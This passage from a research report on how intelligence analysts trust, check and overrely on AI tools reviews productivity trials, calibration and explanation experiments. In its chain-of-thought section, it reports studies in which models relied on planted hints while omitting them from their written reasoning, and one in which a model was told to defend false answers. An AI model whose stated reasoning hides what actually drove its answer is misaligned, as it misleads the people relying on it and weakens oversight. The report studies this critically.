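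That average came from a survey with 7,115 responses. People chose a range for the time they saved each day, and the evaluators used the middle of each range, counting the top range as 60 minutes. They did not time anyone's work. Employees who liked Copilot may have been more likely to answer, and it is hard to estimate how long an email would have taken without help.

The Department for Work and Pensions gave out 3,549 Copilot licences between October 2024 and March 2025, then compared survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users. Its *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

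The 19-minute figure depends heavily on one adjustment. The estimate was 10 minutes before the evaluators accounted for differences between the groups, 11 after they accounted for differences such as grade, age and job, and 19 after they added interest in AI. They argue that AI enthusiasts spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide some of the benefit. This is plausible, but the department had not assigned licences at random or measured how long people took before the trial, so the evaluators can't be sure. All the times were also self-reported.

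The Department for Business and Trade checked some of its staff's estimates by watching people work. It had 1,000 Copilot licences and collected 300 usable diaries in which users recorded their tasks. It then observed six users and five non-users, and an analyst scored their work without knowing who had used Copilot. The table uses figures from its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The diary estimates allow for output that people didn't use and for tasks they did only because they had Copilot. Observed times are in minutes and seconds, and accuracy is out of 5.

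| Task | Saving per task in diaries | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 48 minutes | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | None | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 36 minutes | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users summarised reports much faster and more accurately, which supports what people wrote in their diaries. The Excel results conflict with the diaries, since Copilot users were slower and less accurate. With only eleven people, one weak Excel user could have distorted these results, so they are weak evidence of how well Copilot handles data in general. Copilot users finished their slides nearly eight minutes sooner but with far more errors, which shows why a trial needs to measure both time and accuracy.

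Saving time also doesn't necessarily mean producing more. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on this. Some staff said they used the time for more strategic work, while others attended training or took a lunchtime walk.

Trials of other tools have similar limits. The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* used 424 survey responses from 31 departments to estimate how much time AI saved programmers. The estimate was 56 minutes a day, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. The evaluators warned that respondents might have been too optimistic or counted the same saving under more than one task.

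Evaluations can also be published late. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) came out in September 2026, about 18 months after the department finished trying Redbox, another AI tool for its staff. Meanwhile, public bodies are expanding their use of AI. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial with 30,000 people reported savings of 43 minutes a day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*).

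The AI Security Institute has designed a more rigorous test, a randomised trial of how much AI improves people's productivity on simulated work tasks. It chose tasks that need no specialist knowledge so that the results would apply to many professions. CHART could run a similar trial with trained analysts and realistic intelligence reports, scoring their accuracy and measuring the time they spend checking the AI's work. To measure synergy, it would also have to test the AI alone on the same reports.

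## When should an analyst trust an AI's output?

An analyst should rely on an AI's output when the AI has usually been right about similar material, and check it first when a mistake would have serious consequences. A single accuracy figure isn't enough to identify which outputs to rely on and which to check.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable by putting oneself in the hands of another person or a machine. An analyst relies on a translation when, for example, she pastes it into a report without checking it. She may do this despite distrusting the translation because her meeting starts in ten minutes, or she may trust it and still check it because the rules require it. An agency therefore can't use a survey about trust to measure how often its staff accept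 wrong answers.

An analyst's trust in an AI system is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task. For example, a model might translate Russian news articles well but mistranslate the slang in a phone call between two smugglers. An analyst with calibrated trust would use its translations of the news and send the call to a linguist.

People can trust an AI's output too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon a good system after seeing it make a mistake. Suppose a model gets 95 translations in 100 right and an overworked linguist gets 90. An analyst who sends everything to the linguist after seeing the model make one error will end up with twice as many translation errors. Another system's failure can have the same effect. Hughes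 and colleagues give the example of officials who disregard one AI system because a different one has recently failed in public.

### One million messages

When an agency searches for rare messages, as when it searches for rare attackers, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agency collects one million messages, of which 100 are relevant to an investigation. A system catches 99 per cent of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 10,098 messages, of which 99 are relevant and 9,999 are not, so only about 1 per cent of its flags are correct.

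The system is right about 990,000 of the million messages, so its developer can truthfully call it 99 per cent accurate. But a useless system that never flagged anything would be right about 999,900 of them, or 99.99 per cent.

An analyst sees only the flags, not the 989,901 messages that the system correctly left alone, so in her experience the system is wrong 99 times out of 100. If she spends two minutes on each flag, she will need about 337 hours, or nine working weeks. After a few hundred false alarms, she may start dismissing flags at a glance. She will nearly always be right, but she risks dismissing one of the 99 that matter. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes such alert fatigue as a persistent problem in security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks.

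The flags are still useful, because a flagged message has about a 1 in 100 chance of mattering, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a message picked at random. The analyst should treat a flag as a reason to look at a message, never as proof that it matters. She can trust the system far more when it doesn't flag a message, since only about one unflagged message in a million matters.

A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first system's. Another system with the same error rates would then pass on about 198 of the 10,098 flagged messages, and about half of those would be correctly flagged. But if developers trained both systems on the same data, the second would probably repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

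The agency could also make the system flag more messages to catch the one it missed. Security practitioners who took part in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) worried most about missed attacks, and one wanted language models tuned to lean towards false alarms. In this example, raising the false alarm rate from 1 to 2 per cent would add 333 hours of reading and find at most one more message.

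### When an AI gives its own confidence

Many systems attach a confidence level to each output. The confidence is calibrated if, for instance, outputs given 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time. To test this, researchers run the system on cases with known answers, group its outputs by confidence, and work out how many in each group were right. The table gives invented results for 1,000 translated messages.

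| Model's confidence | Messages | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| 85% | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The model is well calibrated at 95 and 60 per cent but badly overconfident at 85 per cent. Researchers often summarise such results as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of messages. Here the average is 8 percentage points. An analyst would be better off with the table, because the average could seem tolerable and doesn't show the 20-point gap for 400 of the messages.

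Good calibration doesn't make a system useful. One that gave each of the million messages a 0.01 per cent chance of mattering would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which to read.

Calibration also depends on the test material. If developers tested the flagging system on equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant messages, 99 per cent of its flags would be right. They might attach 99 per cent confidence to every flag, when the correct figure for the million messages is 1 per cent. CHART would need to test systems on material in which relevant messages are as rare as in an analyst's real work.

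The Probability Yardstick that UK analysts use defines "likely" as roughly 55 to 75 per cent and "highly likely" as roughly 80 to 90 per cent. An analyst who accepted the model's 85 per cent would call a translation "highly likely" to be correct, when the test supports only "likely". Even a calibrated figure would cover only the translation, not how likely it is that the engines mentioned in the call are meant for drones.

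Analysts also use an Analytical Confidence Rating to rate how sound the basis for a judgement is. The name makes it easy to confuse with a model's confidence. A model might put the chance of an attack at 90 per cent based on one doubtful source. An analyst who agreed with that figure would still have to report a high probability with low confidence.

A model can also become more confident because of its own bias. Hughes and colleagues describe a loop in which a biased model influences what data an agency collects, then makes even more confident predictions from the resulting biased data. Testing the model on cases it had no part in selecting could reveal the problem.

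### What officials and analysts say about trust

The 2024 CETaS study is the most direct public evidence on how UK officials respond to AI-enriched intelligence. Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues reviewed earlier research and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an election security exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government discussed outputs from a fictional but technically plausible AI system.

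The officials scrutinised the AI-enriched intelligence much more closely than they would most other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted other intelligence to back up the outputs. A minority asked for technical details, such as how the developers had trained and evaluated the models.

Officials were generally more confident that AI could identify events than that it could work out their causes. For example, a system might report that 500 accounts had posted the same false claim about closed polling stations within an hour. Staff could check this by looking at the posts. If the system also reported that a foreign government had ordered the campaign, they would need evidence about who controlled the accounts and why. The officials thought AI-enriched intelligence could justify starting an investigation, but not high-stakes action on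 its own. The million messages suggest this is sensible, at least when the AI is looking for something rare.

Hughes and colleagues recommended standard wording for AI's limitations, training for analysts and decision-makers, and a formal accreditation programme for AI systems. They also suggested short expert briefings before major decisions that depend on AI. But one participant thought a report had "gone wrong" if readers needed any skill to interpret it. As a compromise, the researchers proposed keeping assessments plain and offering the technical details on request.

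Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials in the study may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The study also left out operational and tactical decisions, intelligence shared by allies, warrant applications and attacks on the AI systems themselves. And because the system in the exercise was fictional, it had no track record to show whether the officials were right to demand more evidence or too slow to believe a good system.

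The researchers expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became more common in daily life. This is plausible but a little worrying, because using a chatbot to plan a holiday doesn't teach a minister how well another system detects election interference.

CETaS studied analysts in *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), by Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta. According to UKAuthority, a news site about public-sector technology, they found that how analysts handle a system's output depends heavily on the context of their work. They recommended that analysts help test models and the screens that display the results. Knack said one challenge was giving analysts the right amount of technical information about a model's performance to keep their trust at an appropriate level.

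In interviews for *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022), US intelligence professionals described 30 incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI system. They most often mentioned the system's performance and how well it could be explained.

Dorton then looked at how other people affected trust in these incidents and found 27 examples. Ten were about whether users or subject experts had helped develop the system, and seven were about the people who had prepared its data. In four, people who weren't using the AI had confirmed or contradicted its output. One participant complained that analysts labelling the training data could not answer "I don't know".

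That complaint is a good reason to trust a system less, since a model trained on guesses will learn from them. User involvement is weaker evidence, because an agency could invite analysts to meetings about design and win their trust without reducing the system's errors.

### Overreliance in security work

The best recent experiment with professionals comes from Microsoft. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the company's AI agent for sorting suspicious emails that staff report. It randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups and had them classify emails as malicious or harmless. The first group worked without the agent. The second saw the agent's verdicts and brief reasons, with the emails it had classified as malicious at the top of the queue. The third got the emails in the same order but didn't know AI was involved.

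The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two in each queue of 25 by having the agent label one harmless email malicious and one malicious email not malicious. Analysts who saw the verdicts knew that about 80 per cent of the "malicious" verdicts and 95 per cent of the "not malicious" ones were correct. The table compares their accuracy with that of analysts who had no agent.

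| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts correct with agent | Analysts correct without agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 83% |

The differences were statistically significant only where the agent had labelled the email harmless. When it wrongly gave a threat that label, 46 per cent of the analysts who saw the label missed the threat, compared with 17 per cent of those working without the agent. The queue order may have contributed, since analysts with the agent saw these emails later.

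Relying on the agent's "harmless" verdicts also reduced false alarms. In a queue of 25 emails, analysts with the agent correctly cleared about four more harmless emails and missed about 0.3 more threats. They therefore avoided about 14 false alarms for each extra threat they missed, which is worthwhile only if a missed threat does less harm than about 14 false alarms.

Bono argues that analysts shouldn't review the emails the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it. This would save a lot of time, but it would let through every threat the agent wrongly cleared. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still caught 54 per cent of those threats. An agency could instead have analysts check a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the verdicts. CHART could test this independently, which would be valuable because Microsoft both tested and sells the agent.

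How firmly an AI words its answer also affects how much people rely on it. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 non-experts use older language models to help them either spot phishing emails or detect intrusions in network data. In the phishing task, firm wording raised the odds that participants followed the model's advice nearly fivefold, and made them more likely to accept both right and wrong advice.

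Across both tasks, participants gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one 8 times, and kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 14 times. They also corrected 28 of their own mistakes with the model's help. The models were right more often than they were wrong, so participants had more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice, and the counts alone don't show that underreliance was the stronger tendency.

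Relying on the same kind of tool can also make people's answers more alike. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025), 21 master's students worked on security tasks, and the ten with access to language models were generally more accurate. When the students matched defence strategies to threats, all ten gave the same answer for two of the strategies, while only six of the other eleven agreed on either. A manager might mistake agreement between analysts who had all consulted similar models for strong confirmation. With so few students, the result is only suggestive.

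#### Behaviour that reveals overreliance

An agency usually can't tell from a finished report whether its author checked the AI's work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people clicked, scrolled, typed and pasted while using a language model for everyday tasks, looking for signs of whether they had checked its answers. The researchers had planted false information in those answers, including 11 errors in a summary of a scientific article and 20 in advice for a trip to Copenhagen, and they measured how much of it ended up in people's work.

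They found five patterns:

- In trip planning, people who relied on the model too much pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
- People with low overreliance often read the task carefully before turning to the model.
- In a task about ranking survival equipment, overreliant people went back to the model for each choice, while others read its answer once and then worked alone.
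- In the summary task, overreliant people moved quickly between prominent parts of the page and pasted long passages, while others edited specific details.
- Some overreliant people hesitated and questioned the model, but then accepted its answer anyway.

The last pattern matters for analysts because asking a model "are you sure?" can feel like checking. In this experiment, the researchers had told the model to defend its false answers. An analyst who doubts a translation would do better to ask a linguist or look for another source.

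The patterns are correlations from particular tasks, none of which involved intelligence work. An expert may paste a paragraph quickly because she can see at once that it is right, so it would be unfair to judge analysts by how they paste. But the patterns could show CHART's researchers where to look for problems.

Security analysts may already limit their reliance on AI by choosing what to ask it. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) describes a trial in which 45 analysts asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. Most were for routine, low-risk tasks such as editing text and interpreting technical data. This caution avoids some serious mistakes, but it may also leave the analysts without help on harder problems.

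### What reduces overreliance, and what it costs

People can be slow to adjust when an AI gets worse. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Shaoshan Liu (2026) reanalysed five experiments with 1,074 participants. In one, people chose chess moves with an AI adviser whose reliability fell from 80 to 20 per cent after 20 rounds. Their success rate dropped from 70 to 21 per cent over the next five rounds and recovered only to 33 per cent in the five after that. If a translation system failed this suddenly, an analyst could pass on several bad translations before she noticed.

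A common remedy for people following wrong AI advice is to ask for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Participants in two of the experiments answered first, but when the advice was wrong, their accuracy still fell after they saw it, from 51 to 34 per cent among people judging art and from 51 to 44 per cent among dermatology professionals. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so the remedy may have prevented even larger losses.

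The dermatology professionals resisted bad advice fairly well, but when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only about 10 per cent of the time. A remedy that made analysts equally reluctant to change their answers would reduce overreliance, but it would also remove much of the AI's value.

Answering first is also slow, because the analyst has to do the whole job before she gets any help. At two minutes per message, the 20 messages that matter most to an assessment would take a reasonable 40 minutes, but all 10,098 flags would take nine weeks.

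Giving advice only when people ask for it may reduce the harm from bad advice. Shaoshan Liu cites a 2025 study by Nair and colleagues in which misleading advice did less damage when people had requested it. But an analyst asks for help when she has doubts, and the most dangerous mistakes may be the ones she doesn't suspect. She also can't ask about a message that a filter hid from her.

An analyst can read an AI's uncertainty estimate in seconds, but Liu and colleagues warn that poor calibration can undermine it. Even an accurate estimate may not help, since the radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment did worse when they saw uncertain assessments. An agency could show the model's test record, such as "correct in 260 of 400 similar cases", instead of the model's own confidence. CHART could test whether analysts make better decisions with the test record than with a confidence percentage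 from the model.

The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. In one of the experiments that Shaoshan Liu reanalysed, a tutorial reduced errors in self-assessment by about a third among people who had misjudged their own performance. But it made no clear difference to their accuracy when the AI was wrong (an estimated change of −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −8.9 to 6.0).

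Training about a particular system might work better. At the security centre described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers first used an AI assistant in their own work, then offered it to experienced analysts, who learned about its limitations and data sources before using it. A briefing like this takes little effort and is worth giving, but the researchers did not report whether it reduced overreliance.

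Shaoshan Liu also cites a 2025 study by Tatasciore and Loft, in which more transparency about an automated system helped people use it more accurately, while feedback on their trust added little. Feedback on whether each answer was correct looks more promising. Berger and colleagues saw an improvement with it in earlier experiments, though they couldn't show that the feedback was the cause.

An agency could provide this feedback by planting messages with known answers among the real ones. The AI would be right about some and wrong about others, and the analyst would learn the correct answer straight after her decision. Twenty planted messages a week would take about 40 minutes and would let the agency measure both overreliance and underreliance. The planted messages would have to look real, or analysts would learn to be careful only when they recognised a test.

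## Do explanations help people catch AI errors?

Explanations help people catch AI errors when they make an output quicker to check. Most explanations that researchers have tested don't do this, and many instead make people accept more of what the AI produces.

Explainability is the degree to which a person can get understandable reasons for an AI's output. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand the internal workings that produced that output. A system can have one without the other. For example, a language model can give a clear reason for flagging an email account even though nobody, including its developer, knows how the model arrived at the flag.

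An explanation can also persuade an analyst without letting her check anything. Suppose a model's output lists a man under sanctions as the owner of a shipping company. An explanation that the company's structure is typical of sanctions evasion may convince her, but it gives her nothing to look up. If the explanation instead cites the page of a company register that lists him as the owner, she can check the claim within a minute.

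### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides an AI's score among the inputs used to calculate it. One common method uses Shapley values, which began in game theory as a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members.

Suppose a system gives a company a risk score of 10 when it has no evidence. The score is 30 with only item A (an address shared with a known front company), 20 with only item B (a payment from a suspicious bank) and 60 with both. The software finds the Shapley values by adding the items in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the score.

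| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| **Average** | **30** | **20** |

A therefore gets credit for 30 points and B for 20, which together with the starting 10 make up the full score of 60.

These credits are easy to misread. If the analyst learns that the shared address was a clerical error and removes it, the score falls by 40 points, to 20, rather than by the 30 she might expect from its credit. On their own, A adds 20 points and B adds 10. The other 20 points appear only when the system has both, and the Shapley method splits them equally, so the analyst can't tell from the credits how much the two items depend on each other.

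With 30 items there are more than a billion combinations, so software usually estimates the values. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) notes that popular attribution tools such as SHAP and LIME only approximate a model's reasoning. A bigger problem for an analyst is that she can't use even exact values to check whether the payment happened or whether the company deserves a high score.

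Attribution is most useful when it exposes an obviously bad reason for a score. For example, an account might score highly as a suspected hacker's mainly because its owner writes in Russian. But the account may still belong to a hacker, so the analyst would have to investigate it from scratch.

### Cited sources

A citation lets the analyst check an AI's answer. In Fok and Weld's example, someone asks a system where Albert Einstein was born. The system answers "Ulm" and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, so the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone.

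In the first part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. They reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked its sources. Four times, people looked at the sources and still accepted a wrong answer. A larger experiment then found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong ones, according to a summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

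Citations are much better at exposing false claims than omissions. A model could write a summary that cites five reports accurately but leaves out a sixth that contradicts them. An analyst who opened all five would find no mistakes and might trust the summary more as a result.

### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps can look like working notes, but they may not show what produced the answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if they do. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information passes from the request through the written steps to the answer, and unfaithful when information can bypass those steps.

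For example, an analyst might tell a model that she suspects a particular hacking group. The model might then name that group and list several technical reasons, without mentioning her suspicion. If her remark led to the answer, she could mistake her own guess for independent confirmation.

Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments, including a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which models frequently based their answers on a hint but left it out of their written reasoning. It also describes 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models can keep writing out steps long after they have settled on an answer.

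Another test is to remove a step and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports results for 16 models. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary to the answer. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, 74 to 88 per cent of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent were necessary on the sixth, a set of medical questions.

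A low figure doesn't prove that the reasoning was false, because a model may be able to fill in a missing step on an easy question. Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs the steps to get the answer, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. *Lie to Me* (2026) similarly says that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. CHART would therefore need to repeat such tests on each new model, using tasks close to an analyst's own.

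*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change whatever the model called decisive. An analyst can run a simple version of this test. If a model says it flagged an account because of a shared server, she can remove the server from the data and ask again. If the model still flags the account, the server wasn't decisive, though it may have contributed.

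Even faithful reasoning can lead to a wrong answer, for instance if it starts from a forged document. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether a person can check the answer matters more than whether the explanation is faithful. A valid proof would be useful even if the model reached the answer by a shortcut and wrote the proof afterwards. Faithfulness matters more when the analyst can't check the answer and relies on the reasoning instead.

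People also read a model's reasoning less critically when they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who agreed with a model's verdict noticed fewer of the errors researchers had put in its reasoning. An analyst who already suspects a company may therefore be the wrong person to review a model's case against it.

### Study of a model's internals

Interpretability researchers study the model's internal activity instead of reading what it writes. One of their tools, a sparse autoencoder, separates this activity into many smaller patterns. Researchers then try to match each pattern to an idea, such as ships or threats.

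Faithful explanations could help the people who build and approve AI systems for analysts. For example, they might discover that a pattern linked to threats becomes active whenever a message is in Russian, and fix the problem before anyone uses the system. Fok and Weld think faithful explanations are more useful for debugging and auditing like this than for individual decisions.

It offers much less to an analyst who wants to know whether one translation is right. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that explanations of many kinds, from feature attribution to sparse autoencoders, rarely influence real-world work. An agency would also need access to the model's internals, which it may not have if it uses a company's model over a network. Even a complete account of how the model processed a document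 wouldn't show whether the document was genuine.

### What happened when people saw explanations

*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model's comments help people judge another AI's recommendations. In the first experiment, 134 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and 150 predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Each person judged 15 cases with recommendations from a simpler AI model, which was 76 per cent accurate on income and 62 per cent accurate on reoffending.

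GPT-4 wrote comments on how each fact, such as a person's age or education, might have led to the recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no comments, all of them at once, or one at a time in random order. The comments made no significant difference to accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.

In a second experiment, with 447 people on the income task and 397 on the reoffending task, Li and colleagues added a group for whom an algorithm chose the comments. The algorithm estimated the best answer by combining the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what a person would decide alone, then picked comments to steer people towards that answer. In both tasks, this group relied significantly less on wrong recommendations than people who saw no comments. On the income task, 21 per cent of the comments they saw supported the recommendation when it was wrong, compared with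 51 per cent when it was right.

The method works only if the algorithm can estimate when the AI is wrong, and an agency that could do this might simply warn the analyst instead. Li and colleagues caution that someone could use the same method to manipulate decisions. The method would also fit badly with the independence that intelligence assessments require, because the analyst would see evidence selected by software to favour one answer.

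In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.1, and found that explanations mainly made people agree with it more. In their experiment, 240 people each judged whether 16 used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from the model that was right 75 per cent of the time. With explanations, people accepted 74.6 per cent of the right advice, up from 69.9 per cent without them. They also accepted 62.3 per cent of the wrong advice, up from 60 per cent, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

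Persuasion like this improves accuracy when the AI is usually right. Suppose an explanation makes an analyst accept 5 per cent more of an AI's answers, whether they are right or wrong. If the AI is right in 75 of 100 cases, she gains 3.75 correct decisions on average and loses 1.25. If it is right in only 25, she gains 1.25 and loses 3.75. With a system that searches for rare messages, where about one flag in a hundred is correct, most of the extra flags she accepts would be false alarms.

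Mishra and colleagues also showed some people the model's separate assessments of the car's photographs and specifications. These people accepted 64.2 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 58.1 per cent among people who saw only the overall verdict. They trusted the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally likely to be right whether or not the assessments agreed.

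All-source analysts could make the same mistake when a translation, a summary and a risk score agree only because all three depend on one mistranslated call. A useful display would show the source of each piece of evidence as well as whether the pieces agree.

People who saw both explanations and separate assessments made the right decision 66.9 per cent of the time. They would have scored 75 per cent by accepting all the advice, so even the most informative display didn't produce synergy.

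Showing people arguments for and against an answer looks more promising. Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups and showed them answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and mathematics problems. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
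|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't fully support this, because people who saw the reasoning accepted more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones. People shown arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgements of them, so the gap between 54 and 47 per cent is about seven judgements. CHART could repeat the experiment with more people and with intelligence reports.

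People rated the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although a different model wrote them after the AI had answered. If CHART measured only whether analysts liked an explanation, it might recommend the kind that led people to accept the most wrong answers.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefits, which may explain the mixed results. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, people will often just accept the AI's answer.

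Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where the exit was hard to find without help, but made no clear difference in smaller ones. When the researchers wrote the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people did no better than with no explanation. None of the 15 people who saw the route change colour after it crossed a wall accepted a wrong answer. Overreliance also fell when the researchers raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents.

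Fok and Weld found a similar pattern in earlier research. They listed 29 results. In all five where an explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it happened even without the explanation. But Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, and they could already see the results.

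The argument explains a lot, but explanations can also help when checking the answer doesn't take less effort than doing the task. The comments that the algorithm selected in Li and colleagues' experiment reduced overreliance without giving people a way to verify the answer. Even when checking is easy, it helps only if it reveals the mistake. The simulated AI's mistakes in the mazes were designed to be visible, whereas mistakes in a bad summary are rarely so easy to see.

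Suppose a model answers 20 questions and gets two wrong. An analyst would need 30 minutes to answer each question herself but only five to check the cited passage, so she can check all 20 answers in 100 minutes instead of working for ten hours. The checking is worthwhile if the passages expose both errors. But if one answer is wrong because the model left out a report, she will miss the error and may trust that answer more because she checked it.

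### An analyst with a deadline

Checking an AI's work can take far less time than doing the task and still take too long. Suppose an analyst has 30 minutes before a meeting to check a model's summary, which makes 12 claims, each with a cited passage that takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take an hour, compared with two days to research the subject herself, but she has time for only six. She should check the claims that matter most to the judgement and tell the others at the meeting which ones she hasn't checked.

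In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 non-experts up to five minutes to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Each person judged eight claims, with two evidence documents for each. People used the AI's wrong verdicts 36 per cent of the time without an explanation, 39 per cent with an explanation of the verdict and 32 per cent with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. These differences were not statistically significant.

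Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. Of those given an explanation, 55 to 57 per cent opened every document, compared with 83 per cent of those without one. Skipping documents may have been a sensible way to save time, since people with explanations didn't accept significantly more wrong verdicts. But an analyst who trusts the explanation may not open the one document that contradicts the AI.

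The documents were also easy to open, because they were in the same window as the verdict. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which people clicked on links to sources 22 to 28 per cent of the time. The tasks were different, so the layout may not explain the whole difference. Still, putting the exact passage beside each sentence of a summary is a simple change that could save an analyst several minutes of searching.

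CHART could test this by giving some analysts the passage first and others the explanation first, with a strict time limit and some planted errors. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a guide for designers, recommends testing attempts to reduce overreliance with a system's actual users, because such attempts can backfire.

### Sources the reader can't see

A citation doesn't help a reader who isn't cleared to see the source. For example, a minister might read that a company is buying drone engines, with a reference to a secret report. A cleared analyst might need only two minutes to check the report, but the minister can't open it.

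Readers may then judge the evidence by how it is presented. Warren and colleagues withheld the names of their sources and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to work out the sources from the writing style, and some found evidence more credible when it contained statistics. An opponent could exploit this by filling a false report with precise numbers.

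Someone with clearance can check the source on the reader's behalf, which would fit how analysts already work. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six defence intelligence analysts for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*. Four said they kept a trail from their claims back to the original reports, and four said colleagues challenged their conclusions.

A note reading only "verified" would be too vague, because a linguist might have confirmed that a translation matches the recording without knowing whether the speaker was telling the truth. The note should specify what the person checked and what remains uncertain. One five-minute check could serve 20 readers, so it is worthwhile even when it would take too long for each reader to do separately.

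Explanations can also reveal secrets. If a system attributes 40 points of a risk score to a phone call on 3 March, a reader learns that the agency intercepted the call. The agency may have to remove the call and its date, the details that would let someone check the score. CHART could give one group of analysts the full evidence and another group only a note from a colleague cleared to see it, then compare how often each group accepts wrong outputs.

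## How can AI understand what its user wants?

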